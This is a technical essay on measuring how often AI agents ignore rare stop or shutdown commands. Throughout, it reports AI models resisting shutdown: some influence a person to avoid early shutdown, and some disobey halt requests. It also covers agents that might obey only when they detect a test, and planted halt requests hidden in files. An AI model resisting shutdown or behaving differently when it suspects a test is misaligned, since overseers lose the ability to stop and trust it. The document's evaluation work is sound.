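Here i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first ten runs were all long. Another long run would earn 0.59 times the normal reward, and a short one would earn 1.69 times the normal reward. The agent does best by choosing each length equally often and collecting as much as it can in either case.

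The method worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model that answered multiple-choice versions of the task. On 1,000 new prompts, a model trained with the ordinary reward pressed the button every time. The model trained with the new reward pressed it 436 times and always took the best coin available for the length it chose.

This study does not show how f varies with π, because the agent itself chose the share of short runs and nobody sent it stop commands. A further test comes closer to real oversight, because it let the model influence a person who would decide when to shut it down. In the sample prompt, if the model leaves the person alone, the chance of early shutdown is 90% and the expected total is 23.5 coins. Influencing the person cuts that chance to 25% and raises the expected total to 24.5 coins, although the model would collect fewer coins in a short run and fewer in a long one.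 The model with the ordinary reward chose to influence the person in 91% of 100 prompts, compared with 47% for the other model.

The training had rewarded random choice, which could explain a rate as close to one half as 47%. A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* partly addresses this concern with results from two larger models. The average probability of accepting a loss to influence shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B, so both ended well below one half. The Llama model also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so involved no loss or brought a benefit, which suggests it had learned a cruder rule than the intended one.

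The training prompts offered a plain choice between short and long runs, while the test prompts gave various probabilities of shutdown. The training still had some effect on the test prompts, which is mildly encouraging for rare shutdowns. But these were multiple-choice questions, and the training reduced attempts to influence shutdown, not disobedience after a command had arrived.

### Learning from few examples

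A rare command gives a model little to learn from. If 1 in 100,000 training sessions contained an emergency stop, a million sessions would contain about ten, perhaps all typed in English by software engineers. The model might learn to obey those ten but few other stop commands.

Cullen and colleagues found some evidence that variety in the training grids matters. They trained agents for the same number of steps on either 34 grids or 976, and most of the 976 were rotated, reflected or shifted copies of the 34. With one training algorithm, the agents' neutrality score, which measures how evenly they chose between run lengths, was above 0.8 on the training grids in both cases. On new grids, it was 0.52 after training on 34 grids and 0.81 after training on 976.

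Thorstad describes a theoretical argument by Krakovna and Kramar that goes further. Many goals can produce perfect behaviour in training, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any of them. They then consider a new situation in which the agent could shut down or carry on indefinitely. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, swapping the rewards for the two options turns any goal that favours shutdown into an equally likely one that favours carrying on. If there are many ways to carry on and only one way to shut down, most of the possible goals favour carrying on.

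The argument depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood. Before it is trained on stop commands, a language model has already learned a lot about what "stop" means, so it probably generalises from a few examples as a person would expect more often than in some arbitrary way. Most of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested obeyed nearly all the stop requests, which would be surprising if training left the matter to chance. However, the companies that built the models may have trained them on many artificial stop commands, so their compliance doesn't show that a few examples are enough.

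### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers could also make each rare example count for more in training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that this had little lasting effect. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. The weights strongly affected the networks' answers early in training, but the effect had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point.

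Weights probably lose their effect because a large network can get every training example right. Weights matter when a model has to accept errors on one class to avoid errors on another, and a network that makes no training errors doesn't face that choice. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains this formally, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments with the same result. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large values in the network, restored part of the effect. But the influence of a weight then depends on an unrelated setting, as *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also points out.

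There are exceptions. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) found that weighting improved accuracy, even in networks that fitted all their training data, with a loss function under which examples the network already gets right keep more of their influence. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that identify cell types, found that reweighting helped most for the classes with the fewest training examples, with a correlation of −0.77 across 19 rare classes. But the study took the best of six loss functions for each class, which would produce apparent gains by chance, and probably larger ones for the rarest classes, because their scores are the noisiest.

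It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. They usually see most of their training text only a few times, so they may never reach the point where weighting some examples more heavily stops mattering. A model fine-tuned on a small set of stop commands could reach it quickly, and Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of weighting fade when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. Writing new and varied stop commands seems safer than giving more weight to the same ten.

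These findings don't affect the importance weights that correct a test's overall failure rate, because they adjust an average and leave the model unchanged. Poor training doesn't invalidate an inserted-event test either, because if ten examples were too few, the agent should fail in the test as well. But the test would be misleading if its commands resembled the training examples more closely than real commands do. This could easily happen with a public test, because scenarios from existing benchmarks can end up in training data, as Biyani and colleagues warn.

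### When a stop command suggests a test

An agent that could recognise tests might obey stop commands only in tests, and the rarity of these commands in real use could help it recognise them. Suppose that 1 session in 1,000 is a test, that every test contains a shutdown command, and that 1 in 100,000 real sessions contains one. Out of 100 million sessions, 100,000 are tests with a command and 999 are real sessions with one. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 100,000 / 100,999, or about 99%, that a session with a shutdown command is a test.

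Common commands are much weaker evidence of a test. If all 100,000 tests and 5% of real sessions contained an interruption, about 5 million real sessions would have one. An interrupted session would then have only about a 2% chance of being a test.

This calculation gives the conclusion an ideal reasoner would reach if it knew these rates. It doesn't show that any model knows them or reasons this way.

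A test can still be accurate when the agent is 99% sure it is being tested, because a genuine emergency stop would make it equally suspicious. An agent that obeys whenever it suspects a test would then obey the real command too. The test can mislead if other details help the agent tell tests from real use. Suppose the agent is working in a live customer database full of old, untidy records, and such details are 1,000 times as common in real sessions with a stop command as in tests with one. The odds that it is in a test then fall from about 100 to 1 in favour to about 10 to 1 against, or from 99% to 9%, and the agent might disobey. Making the rest of the test session realistic therefore matters more than disguising the command.

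Evaluators could also weaken the clue by leaving the command out of most tests. If only 1 test in 100 contained a shutdown command, an agent that received one would have about a 50% chance of being in a test. But collecting the same number of responses to the command would take 100 times as many tests.

To check how much their tests looked like tests, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to rate transcripts from 0 (certainly real use) to 1 (certainly a test). They averaged the answers to five versions of the question.

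| Source | Score before the shutdown exchange | Score with the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 0.430 | 0.788 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.920 | 0.948 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 0.973 | 0.975 |

The shutdown exchange made the SWE-chat sessions look much more like tests, as the calculation predicts, but the effect was far smaller than in the invented example. If we treat the average scores as probabilities, the exchange multiplied the odds of a test by about 5, compared with 100,000 in that example. Part of the increase may also be unrelated to rarity. Every request came with a note that the operator had signed it, which few developers would write, and the judges also saw the agent's first reply.

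The judges were too suspicious in general, so their scores are not real probabilities. In a separate set of transcripts, they gave those from real deployment an average score of 0.807, slightly higher than for the SWE-chat tests, and those from real evaluations an average of 0.966. By this comparison, the SWE-chat tests looked about as realistic as ordinary use, even with the shutdown request.

These opinions also come from outside judges rather than from the agents that received the requests. A later section covers OpenAI's more direct measurements of evaluation awareness in its own models.

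Terminal-Bench looked the most like a test and had the highest non-compliance rate, but it should have had the lowest if agents behaved better when they recognised a test. On SWE-chat, the judges' average score fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones, while non-compliance stayed roughly level. These results are only weak evidence against the effect, because the three sources also had different interfaces and the agents may have noticed things that the judges missed.

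### Deciding whether a request is genuine

An agent that receives a stop request can make two mistakes: it can ignore a genuine request or obey a forged one. Let p be the probability that the request is genuine, M the cost of ignoring a genuine request, and S the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of pM, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. Stopping is therefore the better choice if:

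p > S / (S + M)

If ignoring a genuine request is nine times as bad as a false stop, the agent should stop whenever p is above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The value of p depends partly on how common genuine requests are. Suppose attackers plant a request in 1 session in 10,000, putting 7% of these requests in the conversation and 93% in command output. Suppose also that people send 70% of genuine requests through the conversation and 30% through command output. The table shows how an agent that knew these rates and had a threshold of 10% would behave.

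| Sessions with a genuine request | p for a request in the conversation | p for a request in command output | f | Planted requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 3% | 30% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |

The wording of the requests and the harm from each of the two mistakes are the same in every row. As genuine requests become rarer, f rises from 0% to 100% because the agent becomes less likely to treat a request as genuine.

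A reliable way to check the sender would nearly eliminate this effect. If a forged signature passed the check once in a million attempts, the odds that a verified request was genuine would be about 10,000 to 1, even in the bottom row. An agent's response depends more on its beliefs about the rates than on the true rates, so a fall in π after training would not change f unless the agent could learn about it, for example from its instructions or memory of earlier sessions.

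Biyani and colleagues ran some of their tests with no signature, no trusted operator and no way to check the request. They counted empty and garbled replies as non-compliance in these runs, but not in the main runs. The second and third columns below include every reply that did not register a stop, so that the two sets of runs are comparable. All the figures are for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Did not stop, check available | Did not stop, no check | Disobeyed the human overseer's halt, no check | Planted halts obeyed, out of 32 |
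|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 |

Without the check, failures to stop were more common in six of the seven models, as the rule would predict. The exception was DeepSeek, which did much better without it. With the check available, 20% of DeepSeek's replies neither stopped nor did any work, so the extra options may have confused it. The changes were smaller on SWE-bench, where no model's failure rate rose by more than about 7 percentage points.

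The planted requests, hidden in files and query results, all used the wording of the human overseer's halt, so the fairest comparison is with genuine requests in the same words. Qwen and Fable 5, the only two models that disobeyed any of these genuine requests, also obeyed the fewest planted ones. One would expect this if the two models simply needed more evidence before stopping.

Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every genuine halt with this wording but only 5 of the 32 planted ones, so the models could evidently tell the two kinds apart fairly well, perhaps by where the halts appeared. Each model received only about 50 genuine halts and 32 planted ones, so small differences could be due to chance.

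Doubts about authenticity explain only part of the non-compliance. None of the six types of request came with proof of authenticity in these runs, yet the models disobeyed 31.1% of token-budget warnings on Terminal-Bench and only 3.1% of the human overseer's halts. Fable 5 disobeyed 70% of the budget warnings. It seems more likely that the models treated the warning as information about the budget than as a forgery. Across both benchmarks, 77% of the non-compliant replies neither postponed nor refused the shutdown, so most contained no explicit decision to reject the request.

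Models also differ widely in how often they obey a request to stop without a check. Biyani and colleagues plainly asked 19 models to stop now during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Seven always obeyed, but Claude Sonnet 5 disobeyed 44% of the time and the small Qwen 3.5 9B disobeyed 78% of the time.

None of these runs varied how common genuine or planted requests were, so the predicted effect of a lower π remains untested. An evaluator could easily test it by stating both rates in the agent's instructions, then measuring f while lowering the stated rate of genuine requests.

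### When people choose to stop an agent

In Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse example, people shut the robot down only when it is outside in the rain. A test that shut it down at random times would mostly do so while it was sorting boxes indoors, where people never shut it down. Tests that insert stop commands at random points in a language model's work have the same problem.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let s be the probability that a person stops the agent at a given moment, and let r be the probability that the agent would disobey a stop at that moment. The average of s over all moments is π. A test that inserts commands at random moments measures the average of r. The failure rate for real stops is:

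f = average of r + Cov(s, r) / π

The covariance, Cov(s, r), is positive if people tend to stop the agent at moments when it is more likely to disobey.

For example, suppose an agent is doing something seriously wrong 1% of the time, and that it would disobey 20% of stop commands at those times and 1% at other times.

| When the commands arrive | Chance of a stop when the agent is going wrong | Chance of a stop otherwise | π | f |
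|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in a test | Equal | Equal | Set by the tester | 1.2% |
| When users interrupt freely | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| When users stop the agent only in emergencies | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 18% |

The agent is the same in all three rows. In the last row, about 91% of the stops come while the agent is going wrong, so f is 15 times as high as in the random test. Running more random trials would only make the 1.2% estimate more precise.

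The value of f changes when people make stops rarer by being more selective about when to use them, as they presumably are with emergency stops. If people instead became half as likely to stop the agent at every moment, the covariance and π would both halve, and f would stay the same.

The effect could also go the other way. An agent that has misread its instructions may be just as wrong about whether it should stop, but one that has just made an obvious mistake may be more willing to stop. There is little direct evidence either way. The timing results show that context can matter a lot, and in unpredictable ways. Qwen disobeyed far fewer late requests than early ones on Terminal-Bench when a signature check was available. Without a check, its non-compliance rose from 35.5% in the first tenth of the recording to 60.0% in the last, although each figure comes from only about 30 replies.

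Evaluators could reduce the problem by inserting stop requests at more realistic moments, such as the points where real users interrupted the agent in the SWE-chat logs. Most of these interruptions were minor, so evaluators would also need recordings in which an agent was doing real damage.

The agent's own conduct also affects which stops occur. Suppose a service has 90 stops a day for minor mistakes, of which the agent disobeys 1%, and 10 for serious ones, of which it disobeys 20%. The agent fails on 2.9% of stops, or 2.9 times a day. A new version makes a third as many minor mistakes but is otherwise the same, so there are 30 minor stops and 10 serious ones. It fails on 5.75% of stops, but only 2.3 times a day. The new version obeys each type of stop as often as the old one did, and f rises only because minor stops make up a smaller share of the total. An evaluator who compared f between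 the two versions without separating the types of mistake would conclude that the agent had become less obedient.

An agent could also receive fewer stops because it avoids situations in which people would interrupt it. In Orseau and Armstrong's small example, the Sarsa agent never enters the state where interruptions happen, so its logs would contain no interruptions. An agent that hid its mistakes, or made none, could produce similar logs. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would have to count how often the agent did something that warranted a stop, whether or not anyone ordered one.

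## How many stop commands it takes to bound a failure rate

An agent that obeys every stop command in a test may still disobey some in use, because a small test can miss a rare failure. If the agent obeys about 3,000 independent commands without a failure, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate per command, f, is below 0.1%. But trials are often not independent, and an evaluator who ignores this can claim a much lower failure rate than the test supports.

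### The limit after a test with no failures

If an agent fails to comply with a share f of stop commands, and the trials are independent, it obeys all n commands in a test with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an AI obeys all n stop commands in a test, and n is more than about 30, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the limit is close to 4.6/n.

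According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, it takes 29 trials without a failure to put the upper limit on the failure rate below 10%, 299 to put it below 1% and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%.

The 95% means that if f were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would have no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that f is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand.

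Many safety tests are too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get a perfect score on a set of 520 harmful prompts 59% of the time. A perfect score still puts the failure rate below 0.57%. On the largest set in that review, which has 2,100 prompts, it would put the rate below 0.14%.

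### When the agent fails a few times

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends the same reasoning to tests with failures. For k failures in n trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate f at which the probability of k or fewer failures is 2.5%. The lower end is the f at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit uses 5% instead, which gives the formula above when k is zero.

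In an earlier hypothetical test, an agent failed to comply with 7 of 500 stop commands, or 1.4%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56% to 2.86%. The textbook approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 0.37% to 2.43%, which is too low at both ends. After a test with no failures, the approximation gives an interval from zero to zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites medical research that recommends exact intervals for this reason.

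Each failure increases the number of trials an evaluator needs to show that f is below 0.1%. The last column shows how often an agent would pass if its true f were 0.05%, half the target.

| Failures allowed | Independent trials needed | Chance that an agent with f = 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

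The test that allows no failures needs the fewest stop commands, but it rejects most agents whose failure rate is half the allowed limit. An agent whose failure rate is a tenth of the limit would pass about 74% of the time.

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying agents trained by reinforcement learning, suggests running more trials only if early results are promising. This saves money, but the evaluator has to allow for the extra chances to pass. If they plan 2,995 trials and extend the test to 4,742 after exactly one failure, an agent with an f of exactly 0.1% would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

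If the developer retrains the model after a failure, the count has to start again. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails 10 times and whose engineers fix each defect. Neither program has a known defect at the end, but Daniels and Tudor would expect more failures from the second.

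Fixing failures also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) gives data from testing a command and control system. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. The most common faults tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. The same probably applies to retraining an agent on the stop commands it disobeyed.

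### Waiting for stop commands or inserting them

If 1 session in 100,000 contains an emergency stop, collecting 3,000 stops takes about 300 million ordinary sessions. The hypothetical service with 10 million sessions a day would need a month. A service with 100,000 sessions a day would need more than eight years, and its developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. An inserted-event test needs only 3,000 sessions because each one contains a stop.

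Three million ordinary sessions without a failure put the overall failure rate, πf, below one in a million sessions. But they contain only about 30 emergency stops, so f, the failure rate per emergency stop, could be as high as 9.5%.

### When 3,000 trials count as 50

ShutdownMod's 3,000 planned trials per model on SWE-chat came from only 50 conversations. Biyani and colleagues found no non-compliance in the 2,994 usable trials for each of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on f would be 0.1%.

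However, the 60 trials from one session share a task, a codebase and much of their history, so something that makes an agent disobey one request could make it disobey the others too. If all 60 trials in a session always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 50 independent results, and the limit would be 5.8%.

This matters because two hypothetical agents that each disobey 5% of stop commands overall can have very different chances of passing. An agent that disobeys at random in every session has practically no chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. One that disobeys every command in 5% of sessions and none in the rest would pass if all 50 sessions tested happened to be good ones, which would occur 7.7% of the time.

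The 5.8% limit holds no matter how strongly failures cluster within sessions, as long as the sessions are independent of each other. Their independence is doubtful because the 50 sessions came from 42 code repositories, so some shared a repository. Counting each repository once would raise the limit to 6.9%.

Biyani and colleagues allowed for clustering in their published intervals by resampling whole sessions of trials. This works for models with some failures. If a model had no failures, every resample also has no failures, so the interval runs from zero to zero. Biyani and colleagues warn that such an interval doesn't show that the risk is zero.

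Their intervals also treat the six request texts as fixed. If every trial with the same text had the same outcome, six texts with no failures would only put an upper bound of 39% on f for new wordings. That assumption is too pessimistic, but wording clearly matters, since Qwen's failure rate on SWE-chat ranged from 1.0% to 18.2% across the six texts.

The zero failure rates also depend on how replies are scored. GPT-5.6-Sol neither stopped nor did any work in 2.0% of its SWE-chat trials, and Grok did the same in 1.4%. If those replies counted as failures, both models would have failure rates above zero.

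Developers' own reports can lead readers to make a similar mistake. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined published results from several companies. One result came from repeated runs on a single task, while others counted a task as solved if any of up to 30 attempts succeeded. The paper warns against treating these counts as independent trials.

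### The design effect

The truth usually lies somewhere between complete independence and identical outcomes. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per session, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same session. ρ is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same. A set of n clustered trials gives about as precise an estimate of f as n/D independent trials.

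A rough estimate of the design effect, D, comes from comparing the width of Biyani and colleagues' intervals with the width that independent trials would give. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench was 3.6%, with an interval from 1.5% to 6.2%. That implies a design effect of about 12, so its 3,000 trials gave about as much information as 240 independent ones. Qwen's rate on SWE-chat was 6.1%, with an interval from 5.0% to 7.2%. Its design effect was only about 1.6, so its trials were equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones.

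For the three models that failed on SWE-chat, design effects ranged from about 1.5 to 1.9. If the four clean models had similar clustering, the limit on f would be about 0.2%. This seems more reasonable than 0.1% or 5.8%, but it is partly a guess, because we can't tell how a model's failures would cluster when it has none, and a model that fails very rarely may fail only in one unusual kind of session.

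An evaluator can reduce the problem by spreading the same number of trials over more sessions. The table shows the approximate upper limit on f after 3,000 trials without a failure. The first two values of ρ are close to those for Qwen on SWE-chat and DeepSeek on SWE-bench.

| Sessions | Trials per session | Limit if ρ = 0.01 | Limit if ρ = 0.2 | Limit if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 0.16% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
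| 300 | 10 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

New sessions cost money to prepare, so running one trial per session isn't always the best use of a budget. If a new session costs c times as much as another trial, the best number of trials per session is about √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ). When c is 20, the best number is about 9 if ρ is 0.2 and about 44 if ρ is 0.01. A small pilot could provide a first estimate of ρ.

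Using few sessions helps when comparing requests or positions, because each comparison is made within the same sessions. ShutdownMod's design suits these comparisons better than it suits bounding f. SWE-chat has almost 18,000 sessions, so a study could use many more than 50, although not all of them are suitable for replay.

### Failure per demand and failure per hour

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for industrial plants also have to choose what to count. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses the probability of failure on demand, which corresponds to f. For a system that has to act more often or continuously, it uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour, which is closer to πf.

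The standard defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, with a target range for each measure. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its guidance on how much failure-free experience each level requires:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
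| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

These numbers come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies it to the lenient end, so it requires only 30 demands without a failure to show a failure rate below 10%. An f of 1.4% would fall in the SIL 1 range, but an actual SIL rating also requires evidence about how engineers designed and built the system.

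It is unclear which measure would apply to an AI agent. The invented service receives 100 emergency stops a day, which would put it in the high-demand category. But if each user's agent counts as a separate system, an agent used for five sessions a day would receive an emergency stop about once in 55 years, which would put it in the low-demand category.

A dangerous fault in a low-demand system can stay hidden until somebody needs the system, as Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*. Engineers look for such faults with periodic proof tests, and the definition of low demand in Electropedia, the standards body's online dictionary, also refers to how often these tests are done. Occasionally giving a deployed agent a stop command would serve the same purpose as a proof test.

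A per-session limit on ignored stops is easier to verify when stops are rare, because the AI can then ignore a larger share of them and still meet the limit. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* reprints guidance that derives the required probability of failure on demand from the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazards. Suppose a company accepts one ignored stop per 100 million sessions. If stops occur in 1 session in 100,000, the share of stops ignored, f, must be below 0.1%, and 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to show this. If stops occur in 1 session in 100, f must be below one in a million, which takes 3 million trials.

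### The limits of testing

Some reliability targets are far too strict to verify by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Even if testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

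Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. To have even 50% confidence in a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours. They attributed this problem to a shortage of evidence and didn't expect better statistics to solve it.

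Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive input, and stop commands come close to it. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, a system that receives 10 inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to reach their target, but one that receives one input a month needs only 16 days. They thought the exception was of little use for flight controls, which receive inputs constantly. They also warned that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers have to check every answer. Emergency stops, however, are rare, and evaluators can insert them in tests as quickly as the model can reply.

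Direct testing can therefore show that f is below 0.1%, but probably not that it is below one in a million. Even if we ran one trial in each of SWE-chat's nearly 18,000 sessions and the AI passed every one, we could only conclude that f is below about 0.017%. A later section covers methods that need fewer samples.

Computing power is often not the main constraint. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, say they did not set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They note that cheaper computers have made very large tests feasible, so doubts about the test itself, such as whether it scores results correctly, matter more.

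Ladkin and Littlewood set strict conditions for using the sample sizes above. Testers must detect every failure, and the inputs in the test must have the same distribution as those in use. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode in which it no longer performs its critical function. If the input that activates this mode never appeared in past use but appears occasionally in a new setting, a long failure-free record will not predict the failures.

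For agents, this condition limits how many trials are worth running, because extra trials don't reduce the error from kinds of stop command that the test omitted. A test can support an upper bound near 0.1% on the failure rate only if the omitted kinds make up much less than 0.1% of real stop commands. After a few thousand trials, an evaluator would probably learn more by looking for missing kinds than by repeating the existing ones.

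Daniels and Tudor object to treating software runs as random trials. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failure from March 2016 through 28 February 2020, then fail the next day. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is no substitute for running one copy for a long time. Ladkin and Littlewood answer that the uncertainty lies in when a program will receive an input that makes it fail. This seems right for f, which is an average over the situations in which people give stop commands. But the objection is still a useful warning about sampling, since a test made of one-hour sessions may be poor evidence about agents that run for weeks.

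### Using prior evidence

Evaluators usually know something about a model before testing it, perhaps how an earlier version behaved or how the new one did on a related test. A Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior distribution over the failure rate f, then updates it with the test results. The beta distribution, Beta(a, b), is a convenient prior. After k failures in n independent trials, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k).

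With Beta(1, 1), which treats all values of f as equally likely, 2,994 clean trials give a 95% probability that f is below 0.1%, almost the same number as before. Suppose the previous version of the model obeyed 2,000 independent stop commands without a failure. If the evaluator thinks the versions are so similar that each old trial counts in full, 994 new trials are enough. If each old trial counts for half, it takes 1,994.

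A strong prior can determine the conclusion almost by itself. Suppose two evaluators see the same 300 clean trials. One starts with Beta(1, 1) and concludes that f is probably below 1.0%. The other starts with a belief equivalent to 10,000 earlier clean trials and concludes that f is below 0.029%. But that evaluator's limit was already 0.030% before the test, so the 300 trials made almost no difference.

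Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian approach but recognised this problem. In their example, an observer can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a program's median time to failure is a million hours only if they essentially believed it already. They argued that such beliefs need a scientific basis, and that a developer's record rarely provides a strong enough one. If a method has succeeded in all n previous uses and the observer has no other information, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last eight models all met a target for f would therefore have a 90% chance of meeting it with the ninth.

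Including evidence from a related test can also mislead. Qwen failed to comply in 27 of 3,000 trials on SWE-bench, or 0.9%. Suppose an evaluator counted those trials equally with 300 new trials on Terminal-Bench, and Qwen failed 35 of the new ones, which matches its actual rate there of 11.7%. The combined estimate would be only 1.9%.

One safeguard is to check whether the prior predicted the results. The prior equivalent to 10,000 clean trials implies only a 2.9% chance of any failure in the next 300. If one failure occurred, the formula would still give an upper limit of 0.046%, but the evaluator should start to doubt the prior. Reporting the Bayesian limit alongside the limit from the new trials alone would let readers see how much the prior contributed.

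### Uncertainty in the overall failure rate

Errors in π and f both affect the predicted number of failures. Suppose reviewers examine a million randomly chosen sessions and find 10 emergency stops. The estimate of π is then 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 1.84 in 100,000. Reviewers also insert 500 stops of the same kind, each in a different session, and the agent fails to comply with 7 of them. The estimate of f is 1.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.56% to 2.86%. At 10 million sessions a day, the best estimate is 1.4 failures a day.

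Multiplying the two lower ends together, and then the two upper ends, gives 0.27 to 5.3 failures a day. This range is wider than necessary, because both estimates are unlikely to be badly wrong in the same direction. When the estimates come from separate data, a common approximation adds the variances of their logarithms:

- For π, the variance is about 1/10, or 0.100.
- For f, it is about 1/7 − 1/500, or 0.141.
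- The total is 0.241, and its square root is 0.49.

Dividing and multiplying 1.4 by e^(1.96 × 0.49), which is about 2.6, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 3.7 failures a day.

The evaluator can also use this calculation to decide what data to collect next. If they ran ten times as many inserted stops and saw 70 failures in 5,000, the interval would narrow to about 0.7 to 2.7 failures a day. Knowing f exactly would narrow it only slightly more, to about 0.75 to 2.6, because the estimate of π would still depend on 10 stops. The evaluator should then search more of the logs to improve that estimate.

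The approximation doesn't work if the test had no failures, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The evaluator can instead multiply two upper limits, each with 97.5% confidence, to get a limit with at least 95% confidence. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, the upper limit on f is 0.12%. Multiplying that by the upper limit on π, 1.84 in 100,000, gives at most 0.23 failures a day, or about one every four days.

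## Replaying real conversations to forecast failure rates

A developer that already runs a popular service can test a new model by replaying recorded conversations from that service and counting how often the model's replies go wrong. The cases come from real use, so nobody has to guess how common each kind is. OpenAI's version of this method, Deployment Simulation, gave fairly good forecasts of common misbehaviour, but a replay of the size OpenAI used would probably contain no emergency stops.

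### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the live service.
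3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
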